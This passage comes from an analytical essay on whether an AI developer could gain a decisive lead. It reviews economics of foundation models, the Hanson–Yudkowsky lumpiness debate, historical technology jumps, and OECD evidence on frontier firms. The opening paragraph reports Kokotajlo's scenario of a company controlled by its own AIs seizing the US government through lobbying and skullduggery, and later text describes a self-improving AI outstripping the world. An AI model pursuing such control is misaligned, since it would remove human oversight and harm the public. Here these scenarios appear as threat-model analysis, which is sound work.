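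Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how a company might take over. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war, but he did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company, probably already under the control of its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". The company would need an advantage in persuasion and political influence, but not an army that could defeat everyone else's.

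### Economic forces that favour leaders

If a lead tends to shrink as progress speeds up, the case for concentration depends on forces that might lengthen it. Kokotajlo's review suggests that a leader might keep its innovations to itself, lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, attract talented staff and investors, and collect data from its users. Economists who study the AI industry have examined some of these forces in more detail.

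**Fixed costs.** Foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, are expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A company that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of 2 cents, while one that sells 10 billion has an average cost of 11 cents. The larger company can make a profit at prices that would cause the smaller one to lose money. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than separate companies can.

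But a model soon goes out of date, and the leader then has to pay for another. Each new generation gives a well-funded competitor a chance to enter. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected first movers to have a large advantage but to need large, continuing investments to keep it. They also expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

**Access to capital.** The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that high training costs exclude most companies. Larger models that use more computing power tend to perform better, and better models attract more demand, which can help pay for the next model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. It also cites estimates that three companies had 74% of the global cloud computing market in 2023, and that NVIDIA had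 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. A shortage of chips or electricity hurts a small developer more than a company that already owns its data centres.

Capital also flows to challengers, though. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked among the top three on a widely used leaderboard. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) took this as a sign that someone willing to spend enough could still challenge the leaders. Anyone who cannot raise billions of dollars is still shut out, but one company is less likely to keep a lasting lead.

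**Data from users.** A company can use its customers' questions and corrections to improve its model, which may attract more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which data loses its value. It concludes that when the ratio between them passes a threshold, the market moves towards monopoly even if nobody behaves anticompetitively. It argues that training on static public datasets favoured competition, whereas training on human feedback and AI-generated synthetic data pushes the industry over the threshold. However, a developer can produce synthetic data without having any customers, so this data may help the developer with the best model more than the one with the most customers.

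**Network effects.** A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as others join. The OECD lists them as a feature of AI applications, where they can keep people on the most popular service even when a competitor has a better model. They therefore concentrate use more directly than capability, although the income and data from a service's users may later help its owner build better models.

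Experienced companies have an advantage in tacit know-how, which engineers pick up by doing the work and rivals cannot get by reading the companies' papers. The OECD lists learning by doing among the features that concentrate chipmaking, and expects cumulative learning to make leadership in foundation models last longer. A leader keeps this advantage only as long as it keeps enough of its researchers.

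The short history of large language models shows that these forces do not necessarily protect a technological lead. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Competition was so fierce that prices barely seemed to cover the cost of running the models, let alone training them. OpenAI still kept a significant lead in users and revenue, so its early start helped it more commercially than technically.

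Leaders could protect their technology better by not offering their best models to everyone. The OECD warns that a developer might give favoured partners access to its most capable models and exclude their competitors. It also lists AI's growing ability to improve itself as a feature that could entrench the leading developers. If a developer kept a much better model for its own research and sold only weaker ones, its rivals could neither use the better model nor study it. This would not make the lead permanent, but it would weaken the market incentive to share that Christiano's argument partly relies on.

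## Do a few innovations account for most progress?

Kokotajlo's hoarding model treats all innovations as equally valuable, so the leader's three extra innovations put it only 19 days ahead. If one of them were worth 60 ordinary innovations, the runner-up would be about a year behind. Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. A team might get far ahead by finding one insight worth years of ordinary work, but not by making its share of many small improvements that happen in many places.

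### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on Hanson's blog in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. The institute published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions.

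In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are, where architecture means the general design of a mind, as opposed to the knowledge it contains. If one team discovered a powerful insight of this kind and built an AI around it, the AI might find further insights more efficiently than all the other teams who share their results put together. It could rebuild itself around each new insight until, after a few weeks, it knew more than the rest of the world combined. The general advantages of computers over brains would not produce this lead, because every team has them.

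One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting such insights was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating knowledge through culture, which brings only minor benefits until a species is good enough at it. Second movers made large gains in the farming and industrial revolutions, but chimpanzees couldn't copy human culture well enough to benefit. His reply implicitly concedes that a modest initial difference can produce an enormous lead when followers can't copy the leader.

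Hanson doubted that powerful insights are common, mainly because most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. Intelligence covers a huge range of tasks, and he thought innovations that improve so many at once were especially rare. He also reported that older AI researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, so he thought new architecture deserved "only small credit".

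The success of deep learning is some evidence against part of this view. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast stock of knowledge. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's model implied deep learning couldn't work. In that model, intelligence needs custom engineering for each skill, whereas deep learning applies a general method with a lot of computing power. But Hanson also predicted that advanced AI would get its abilities mainly from vast content and computational resources, which describes large language models fairly well.

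Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. This Go program used none of what humans had learned about the game, yet played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one unusually big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

### Hanson's citation test

In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test that didn't depend on single examples. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He pointed to an article in *Science* that divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, and found that the distributions for most disciplines lie on the same curve. A paper with ten times the average number of citations is therefore about as rare in one of these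 disciplines as in another.

Hanson did not measure machine learning separately. He predicted that its recent citations would be about as uneven as those of most fields, and said he would change his mind if they were much more uneven, even if only in the last five years.

The curve that the disciplines share is heavy-tailed. Most papers receive few citations, while a small number receive far more than the average. Innovations may vary in value in a similar way, but a heavy tail does not settle whether the small ones or the large ones matter more in total. Consider two imaginary fields with 1,000 innovations each:

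| Innovations | Value of each in field A | Value of each in field B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 small | 1 | 1 |
| 90 medium | 10 | 4 |
| 9 large | 100 | 16 |
| 1 largest | 1,000 | 64 |
| Total value | 3,700 | 1,468 |
| Share from the 900 small | 24% | 61% |
| Share from the largest | 27% | 4% |

Both fields have heavy tails, but only field B fits Hanson's claim that small innovations provide most of the value. Suppose ten teams keep all their work secret, and each has an equal share of the value from everything except the largest innovation, which one team finds. That team ends up with 4.7 times as much value as any other team in field A, and about 1.5 times as much in field B.

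Hanson's test could show that machine learning is about as lumpy as other fields, but not whether those fields resemble A or B. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about his use of the term, raises a related objection by asking whether Yudkowsky's argument would hold even with typical lumpiness. It might if other fields resemble A.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of an innovation's size. Hanson acknowledged that they might depend on an advance's rank within its field, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, innovations of the same rank in fields A and B would get the same number of citations, even though the largest in A is worth 16 times as much as the largest in B. Researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, which exaggerates the difference between the top papers and the rest. They also can't cite a method that a company keeps secret.

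He suggested that patent values might be more directly relevant. But a patent's value to its owner depends on the size of the market and how well the patent keeps competitors out. A small improvement to a best-selling drug can be worth more than a major discovery that nobody can sell yet.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked directly for large jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived compared with the previous trend. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year, reached 600 units five years ago, and is now at 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took 5, so the advance arrived 95 years early.

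The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. They counted a jump of at least 100 years as large, and as robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend. They found:

- 88 jumps of more than ten years, which came from 63 events and appeared in 20 of the trends
- 14 jumps that were both large and robust, which came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends

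In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported that large robust jumps accounted for, on average, about 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a rough upper bound on how common jumps are. The findings support Hanson's view, though Grace found large jumps more common than she had thought.

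The 14% does not exactly measure the share of progress due to large innovations, because an innovation can speed up progress without causing a jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but the immediate increase in books was not much larger than increases in nearby centuries. The measure also needs an existing trend, so AI Impacts deals separately with metrics that start from zero. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that such metrics must begin to rise at some point.

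A series of small innovations can also produce a jump. Aircraft had gradually become faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Lumpiness* describes the same possibility for AI. Many small insights might bring little improvement until the last one makes the whole system work.

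Many of the jumps also gave little power to those who owned the technology. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous known record of about one mile. But its payload was small, and it could hit only targets the size of a city. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other metrics.

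Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of more than ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend, and the best chess programs improved smoothly. An advance worth nine years of ordinary progress would fall below the study's ten-year threshold, yet Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive in AI.

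Commenters on an AI Impacts post, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, debated whether such history can teach anything. One argued that some smooth measure can always be found afterwards, so the claim that technology progresses smoothly "explains everything and therefore nothing". Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of energy. The commenter expected that if humanity survived a sudden AI takeoff, someone would draw a smooth curve through it, because each self-improved system would be only modestly better than the last. The post's author replied that he was describing what usually happens, and that nuclear weapons were an exception with identifiable causes.

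The objection holds against anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the data, including someone who chooses one that shows a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The measure should follow from the question. Someone asking about military dominance in 1945 would care more about how much destruction one aircraft could carry than about the cost of each kiloton, and by that measure the bomb was an enormous jump.

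### Which innovations drove progress in AI

AI researchers can estimate how much compute (the computing power used to train a model) an innovation saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 20,000-fold in nine years. It attributed about 20% of this reduction to the Transformer, the 2017 architecture that most language models now use. That share is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The percentage is calculated on a logarithmic scale because savings multiply. If two innovations each cut the compute needed tenfold, the total saving is 100-fold and each accounts for half of it.

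Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributed a much larger share of progress to the Transformer. They changed the components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

They then compared Transformers of various sizes with the LSTM, the architecture that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. By extending this trend to the compute available in 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, out of a total reduction of 3,360 times, or 72% on the logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing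 compute between larger models and more training data, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two innovations made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

This is strong evidence for lumpiness if the trend holds at larger scales, which nobody has tested. The 2023 estimate is for about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM experiments used, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, which may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

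Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly tested how much better data contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They point out that small experiments may miss the main benefit of better recipes, which was to make much larger training runs possible.

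The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The earliest recipe that Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their period begins after the largest innovation in the other study. AI progress looks uneven over a period that includes 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, but may look much smoother over a later one. Each year's training text also combined many changes, so we can't tell whether a single technique produced most of the 12-fold gain.

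### Whether large innovations stay with their inventors

A follower can overcome a large innovation either by copying it or by making enough ordinary progress of its own, so its lag is the shorter of the two times. An innovation worth ten years of ordinary progress gives its owner a lead of only six months if rivals can copy it in six months, the same lead as an innovation worth six months of progress that nobody copies. The larger innovation still creates a much bigger gap while the lead lasts, which matters if the owner can use that time to stop its rivals. The atomic bomb was worth 7,000 years of ordinary progress, but the United States had a monopoly on it for only four years.

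The Transformer gave its inventors no lasting lead. Google researchers published it in 2017, and by September 2023 the clear leader among language models was OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind researchers also published Chinchilla scaling, so competitors had access to both of the innovations that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Companies keep more of their recent methods secret, but secrecy does not guarantee a long lead. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months.

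*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines whether developers have lasting private advantages, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Consistent differences between developers explained 14–18% of the variation in scores in the main results, and up to 34% in some narrower groups of models.

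These private advantages mattered most for small, efficient models. At the frontier, greater compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, and the compute used for the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. A developer with excellent secret methods but little compute would therefore have struggled to take the lead.

The study is better at detecting permanent advantages than temporary ones because it gives each developer a single fixed level of efficiency for the whole period. If a company made a breakthrough and kept it secret for six months, most of the effect would be counted among the unexplained differences between models, which made up 32–47% of the variation. The study could therefore miss a short but large lead, the kind Bostrom worries about.

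Even an innovation that everyone knows about can increase concentration if it works better at larger scales. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the switch to Transformers made compute hundreds of times more effective for the largest developers, but less than ten times more effective for those working at the smallest scales. Such innovations are also harder for small developers to discover, because their small experiments may show little benefit and lead them to abandon the idea.

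## Productivity of the leading firms and the rest

Large AI developers can gain more than small ones from a method that everybody knows. Economists have found similar differences among ordinary companies. Firms in the same industry can buy the same machines and software, yet some produce several times as much per worker as others. This gap widened across many rich countries during the 2000s. That looks like strong evidence that technological capability concentrates in a few leaders, though its strength depends on what the productivity figures measure and whether the same firms stay ahead.

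### The frontier and the rest

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, studied company accounts from 24 OECD countries between 1997 and 2014. For each year, they ranked the firms in each industry by productivity across all the countries, and called the top 5% the global frontier and the rest laggards. The frontier had about 80 firms in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in the industries with the most firms, such as retail and construction.

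Their simplest measure is labour productivity, the value a firm adds to the goods and services it buys in, divided by its number of employees. Another version of the study, the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, reports that frontier firms were three to four times as productive as the others in 2013. It gives these growth rates for 2001 to 2013:

| | Frontier firms, growth per year | Other firms, growth per year | Increase in the ratio between them over 12 years |
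|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 46% |

About three-quarters of the labour productivity gap that had built up between frontier firms and other firms by 2013 was already there in 2007. Between 2001 and 2007, labour productivity grew by 4–5% a year at frontier firms and by about 1% a year at the others. After the financial crisis, growth slowed to about 1% a year at frontier firms and stopped at the others.

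In services that rely heavily on information and communication technology (ICT), such as programming and data storage, the top 2% of firms also became more productive relative to the rest of the top 5%. This hardly happened in other services. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the gap between the very top and the rest of the distribution grew by up to 0.6–0.9 log points in ICT and data services, compared with 0.3 in other services. This means the productivity ratio was multiplied by as much as 1.8 to 2.5 in ICT and data services and by 1.35 elsewhere.

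In ICT services, a few firms were pulling away from competitors that were themselves very productive, which is closer to what people fear from AI. However, if 80 firms make up 5% of a typical industry, the top 2% still contains about 32 firms.

### Capital, prices and technology

A firm can raise its output per worker by buying more equipment, without improving its technology. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal therefore also estimated multi-factor productivity (MFP), the output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Suppose a firm keeps the same staff, doubles its capital and produces 50% more. If each 1% of extra capital normally adds a third of 1% to output, doubling capital accounts for a 26% increase. Dividing 1.50 by 1.26 gives 1.19, so MFP grew by 19%.

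In manufacturing, capital per worker grew slightly faster at other firms than at frontier firms, so the widening gap in labour productivity came entirely from multifactor productivity (MFP). In services, frontier firms increased their lead in both capital per worker and MFP, though MFP seems to have mattered more before the crisis.

Measured productivity also depends on prices, because company accounts record money and not the quantity of goods a firm makes. A steelmaker's accounts gave its total sales of steel bars, but not how many tonnes it sold or what it charged per tonne. The sales figures were corrected for inflation industry by industry, which doesn't remove price differences between firms in the same industry. If two bakeries bake the same number of loaves with equal staff and ovens, but one charges twice as much because it has no local competitor, that one will appear far more productive.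 A widening MFP gap could therefore mean that frontier firms had gained more power to charge high prices.

To separate productivity from market power, the study estimated each firm's mark-up, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. The estimate is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more labour, divided by the share of value added paid in wages. A firm facing strong competition hires workers until the two are equal. A firm with market power stops earlier, because it earns more by producing less at a higher price. If 1% more labour would raise output by 0.7% but wages are only 50% of value added, the estimated mark-up is 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, so the price is 40% above the cost of an extra unit. The study then subtracted the logarithm of the mark-up from the logarithm of multifactor productivity (MFP).

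In manufacturing, mark-ups did not explain the divergence. In services, frontier firms raised their mark-ups relative to other firms before the crisis, and correcting for this removed about a third of the pre-crisis divergence. Much of that increase reversed afterwards. Over the whole period, market power accounted for less than a third of the divergence in services, and the paper attributed most of it to technology "broadly defined".

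The correction could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that firms can freely adjust how many people they employ, which is doubtful where dismissing workers is difficult, although using materials in place of labour gave similar results for 18 countries. The correction also applies one estimate of how labour affects output to every firm in an industry. A firm that had replaced half its staff with good software would pay a small share of its value added in wages, so the method would count part of its technological advantage as market power.

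"Broadly defined" also covers a great deal. The balance sheets behind the capital estimates leave out much of what firms spend on training, brands, new ways of organising work and some research. If frontier firms invested more in these, the returns would appear as MFP. A better-trained workforce is a form of capability, but a popular brand is much less clearly one.

### Why the authors suspect slower diffusion

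A widening gap could mean that know-how had stopped spreading, or only that leaders had started inventing faster. If leaders were only inventing faster, industries with a rapidly widening gap should have done well overall, but the OECD study found that they did worse. A gap about 35% wider, roughly the increase between 2001 and 2007, was associated with a 3.5% lower industry-wide MFP level. The whole productivity slowdown lowered MFP in OECD countries by about 6% over those years. The study inferred that laggards had run into new obstacles.

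They also tested catch-up directly and found that firms further behind grew faster on average, as theories of catch-up growth predict. But this effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the end of the period, mostly before 2007. For example, a gap that added 1 percentage point to a firm's annual growth in the late 1990s would have added only about 0.7 by the end.

As with Abramovitz's countries, some of this apparent catch-up may come from errors in the data. If the accounts became more accurate over time, this false catch-up would shrink, and diffusion would appear to slow even if it had not. The same decline appears among firms of different sizes and ages, so a change in the mix of firms is unlikely to explain it, but a general improvement in accuracy still could.

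They offer two reasons why diffusion might have slowed. Using a new technology well may now require more tacit know-how and more spending on skills and organisation. Or competition may have weakened, so that laggards no longer had to improve to stay in business. The share of young firms in the data fell, and old firms with at least two consecutive years of losses became less productive but more likely to survive.

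Some of the widening gap between leading firms and the rest could be due to weak firms staying in business when they would once have gone bankrupt, rather than to technology spreading more slowly. Suppose ten laggards have productivities spread evenly from 10 to 100, for an average of 55. If the weakest two had closed, the average of the remaining eight would have been 65. Keeping all ten in business makes the average laggard 15% less productive without affecting what any firm can learn from the frontier.

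### The effect of market reforms

If weak competition was part of the cause, the gap should have widened less where governments opened markets. The paper tested this in ten service industries between 1998 and 2013, using an OECD index that scores anti-competitive regulation from 0 to 6. Reforms were most extensive in telecommunications, modest in retail, and minimal in professional services such as law and accounting.

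The gap in multifactor productivity between the leading firms and the rest widened faster where reform was slower. In legal and accounting services it grew by 3.8% a year, and an estimated 1.7 percentage points of this would not have happened if reform had gone as fast as in telecommunications. On average across the services examined, equally fast reform might have prevented up to 50% of the increase.

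Governments may reform an industry because it is doing badly, or leave it alone because inefficient firms lobby them. To separate the effect of reform from its causes, the paper predicted each country's reforms from how strictly it had regulated the industry at the start and how much other countries were reforming it. These should influence a government's decisions without directly affecting its firms. The estimated effect became larger but less precise, and was not always statistically significant after correcting for mark-ups. Reform may therefore have narrowed the gap partly by forcing leading firms to cut their prices, which would not help other firms acquire their technology. The 50% is best read as an upper estimate for a group of regulated services, and is little guide to an industry like AI, in which few such rules kept new firms out.

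### Whether the same firms stay ahead

The frontier firms are selected again each year, so the frontier's growth rate is not the growth rate of any particular firm. Suppose firms A, B and C have productivities of 100, 80 and 60 in one year and 90, 120 and 60 the next. The highest productivity has risen by 20% because B has replaced A as the leader, while A's own productivity has fallen by 10%.

Turnover of this kind was common. The OECD study traced service firms at the frontier back to where they had been two years earlier, ranking them by MFP:

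| Position two years earlier | Frontier firms of 2001–2003 | Frontier firms of 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 5% | 33% | 43% |
| Between the top 5% and the top 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Between the top 10% and the top 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Not in the top 20% | 50% | 37% |

The paper emphasises that it became harder to reach the frontier from below, which supports the case for concentration. But even in the later period, most frontier firms had not been there two years before. A typical service laggard, with productivity 3.5 times lower than the frontier's, would need more than 300 years to reach the frontier's present level at the laggards' average growth of 0.4% a year. Yet more than a third of the firms at the frontier had come from outside the top fifth within two years.

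Part of this movement is probably noise. A consultancy that wins one very profitable contract may enter the top 5% for a year without becoming more capable. Noise makes the frontier look further ahead than it is, because firms at the top of any ranking are there partly through luck. It would explain a *widening* gap only if luck had become more important, and the gap still widened when each firm's productivity was averaged over three years.

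The results show that productivity became more unequal across firms, but they are much weaker evidence that leaders could keep their lead. To gain a decisive advantage, a company would need to stay at the top year after year. The rise from 33% to 43% is a move in that direction, though from a low starting point.

### Firms missing from the data

The accounts come from Orbis, a commercial database built for comparing companies' finances. It covers larger firms better than small ones, so Andrews and colleagues kept only firms that averaged more than 20 employees. They add that the American data come basically from companies listed on the stock market. The database probably includes many of the world's leading firms, but it misses many ordinary American laggards.

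The database also covered more firms over time. To keep smaller firms from filling the frontier as coverage grew, the study fixed the number of frontier firms in each industry at 5% of the industry's median number of firms over the period. But if an industry had 1,000 firms in the early data and 2,200 in the later data, with a median of 1,600, its frontier would always have 80 firms, which would be the top 8% at first and the top 3.6% at the end. The frontier would become more exclusive, and might seem to pull away for that reason alone.

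Andrews and colleagues report that the gap also widened when they used a true top 5% each year, so this choice does not create the result. They found a similar pattern with the top 10%, with narrower definitions of each industry, and after excluding multinational groups, which can make a subsidiary look productive by moving profits to it. These checks make it likely that the gap really widened in the 2000s, but they are less helpful for establishing exactly how much it widened.

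### Evidence since 2013

The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* uses a newer edition of the database to extend the comparison to 2020, and again reports a widening gap in labour productivity in both manufacturing and services. Because its data start in 2003, they include the pre-crisis years when the gap grew fastest, so the overall result is only modest evidence that the gap kept growing after 2013.

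Labour productivity in small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) was 65% of that in large firms in 2024, and the gap had widened since 2013 in most countries with data (OECD, 2026). But size is a poor proxy for closeness to the frontier, since about 95% of the variation in productivity within an industry is between firms of similar size. In business services, the OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes* finds that firms with 50 to 249 people often match or outperform larger ones. The gap between small and large firms can therefore widen while the gap between the best firms and the rest remains stable.

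National studies have found a similar pattern. Andrews and colleagues cite earlier work that found productivity becoming more dispersed within the United States, Britain and France. In *The role of firm size in the Canada-U.S. labour productivity gap*, Gu and Lesica (2025) report that Canadian business productivity fell from 83% of the American level in 2002 to 73% in 2019. They attribute 60% of the 2019 gap, or about 16 of the 27 percentage points, to Canada's larger share of small firms and to how far those firms trail large ones. They attribute the other 40% to Canadian firms being less productive in general.

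*Rewiring Europe* (2026) argues that Europe's main constraint is now that innovation translates weakly into broad productivity gains, because firms struggle to grow and to absorb new technologies. It finds slow growth within most industries, so a shortage of high-technology industries cannot be the main reason for Europe's slow growth. This is consistent with slow diffusion, but growth within an industry could also be slow because its leaders are inventing little.

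Nothing in the later evidence suggests that the gap has closed. There is fairly good evidence that it kept widening up to 2020, but the evidence after that is indirect.

### A model in which diffusion slows

Akcigit and Ates (2019), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, looked for a single cause behind ten changes in the American economy since about 1980. Among these changes, productivity differed more between firms, sales became more concentrated, mark-ups and profits rose, and fewer new firms entered. They studied the changes together in the hope that few causes could explain all ten, though many could explain any one.

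In their model, each product has two competing firms, a leader and a follower. A typical innovation raises a firm's productivity by 4.4%, which counts as one step. The two firms sell identical goods, so the leader takes the whole market by charging just what it would cost the follower to produce them. The further ahead the leader is, the higher its mark-up:

- A leader 5 steps ahead is 1.044^5, or 1.24, times as productive. Its price is 24% above its cost, and 19% of its revenue is profit.
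- A leader 10 steps ahead is 1.54 times as productive. Its price is 54% above its cost, and 35% of its revenue is profit.

The leader invests in research to extend its lead, and the follower invests in the hope of eventually overtaking it. Each decides how much to spend. A follower's innovation usually moves it up one step, but about 4% of the time it brings the follower level with the leader. New firms also invest in research, and a successful one replaces the follower.

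A follower can also catch up with the leader without inventing anything, when the leader's knowledge reaches it. This happens at random, at a rate called knowledge diffusion. In the model of the economy before 1980, the rate is 2.78% a year, which gives a follower about a 24% chance of catching up this way within ten years. By 2010 the rate is 1.09% a year, and the ten-year chance is about 10%.

When this rate falls, leaders stay ahead for longer, so more industries have a large gap between leaders and followers, and mark-ups and profits rise. Followers that are far behind see less chance of overtaking and spend less on research. Potential entrants also have less to gain, since they would normally begin as followers. Leaders have less reason to innovate because their rivals are weaker.

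Akcigit and Ates compared slower diffusion with three other changes between 1980 and 2010: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry. Tax cuts and subsidies, introduced one at a time, did not produce most of the trends. Higher entry costs reduced the number of new firms but had little effect on mark-ups, partly because followers were less likely to be replaced and so did more research. Only slower diffusion reproduced the direction of all the trends.

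The authors then let all four changes happen together, and removed each in turn to see how much difference it made. Slower diffusion accounted for 84% of the rise in mark-ups that the model produced, 79% of the rise in profits, 71% of the fall in young firms' share of employment, and 51% of the fall in entry. These were trends the authors had used to set up the model. They also compared it with five trends they had not used:

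| | Change in the data | Change in the model | Share of the model's change due to slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gap between leaders and followers | +25% | +8% | 84% |
| Concentration of sales | +5% | +1% | 96% |
| Labour's share of income | −8% | −5% | 79% |
| Movement of jobs between firms | −7% | −9% | 49% |
| Differences between firms' growth rates | −8% | −11% | 136% |

(A share above 100% means that the other changes, on balance, pushed the other way.)

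The percentages in the last column refer to changes in the model, not in the data. Slower diffusion accounts for 84% of the widening in the model, but the model produces only 8 of the 25 percentage points in the data. Slower diffusion therefore accounts for 6.7 points, or just over a quarter of the observed widening. The comparison is rough, because the 25% is an average for manufacturing across OECD countries while the model represents the United States. Still, other causes could explain much of the productivity gap. The model does better on mark-ups and entry, but its settings were chosen to match those.

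Akcigit and Ates inferred the 60% fall in diffusion from a model rather than measuring it directly. They found the values of the diffusion rate and the entry cost that best reproduced the American data, so the estimate depends on the model being right. Some other force that protects leaders from followers might work equally well in the model. They say their result doesn't make slower diffusion the only cause, but they support it with evidence that patents have become more concentrated in the largest holders.

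The model also implies that leaders put less effort into improving when followers fall behind. But in the OECD data, productivity at frontier firms grew by 4–5% a year in the early 2000s, when the gap was widening fastest, so leaders seem to have sped up. Frontier growth slowed after 2007, but the financial crisis is an obvious alternative explanation.

### Other explanations for the gap

A firm can know how a leader's software or other intangibles work and still find it unprofitable to do the same. Suppose a warehouse system costs $10 million to develop and saves $1 on every parcel. A company that ships 20 million parcels a year recovers the money in six months, while one that ships 500,000 needs 20 years. The productivity gap between them widens when the system becomes available, even if its design is public. This would slow the spread of use even if knowledge spread as fast as before.

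Several findings support this explanation. Akcigit and Ates cite the economist James Bessen, who found that sales were more concentrated in industries that used more information technology. The OECD's follow-up work found that business groups that were already leading gained more market share in industries that relied heavily on intangible assets, such as software and research. The gap within the frontier also widened most in ICT services. In a model with a diffusion rate, all of this might appear as a failure of knowledge to spread, because the follower does not catch up in either case.

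Better-informed customers and larger markets may have moved sales towards the most productive, or "superstar", firms. David Autor and colleagues argue that concentration rose in this way because competition became stronger. This shift cannot by itself explain the OECD result, because the study's averages count every firm equally. Moving customers from a weak firm to a strong one would leave the productivity gap unchanged unless the strong firm also became more productive as it grew.

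Others think competition has weakened. American authorities may have enforced competition law less strictly, and a study of the pharmaceutical industry found that some large companies buy young rivals before they become a threat. Weak competition raises mark-ups and lets inefficient firms survive. Mark-ups explain less than a third of the divergence in services and none in manufacturing, so higher prices cannot be the main cause. Weaker pressure on less productive firms could still matter.

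Low interest rates are another possible cause of the gap. Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argue that when rates are very low, leaders invest more than followers to protect a position that will pay off far in the future. Akcigit and Ates tested a fall in interest rates in their model and found that it moved some of the ten trends in the wrong direction. Most of the gap had opened before the financial crisis began, which is a problem for theories that attribute it to firms cutting back on new technology during the crisis.

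If knowledge has stopped spreading, AI companies that are behind will struggle to catch up even with plenty of money. If the problem is large fixed costs, a well-funded follower can catch up, as xAI did, but smaller ones cannot.

### The criticism from ITIF

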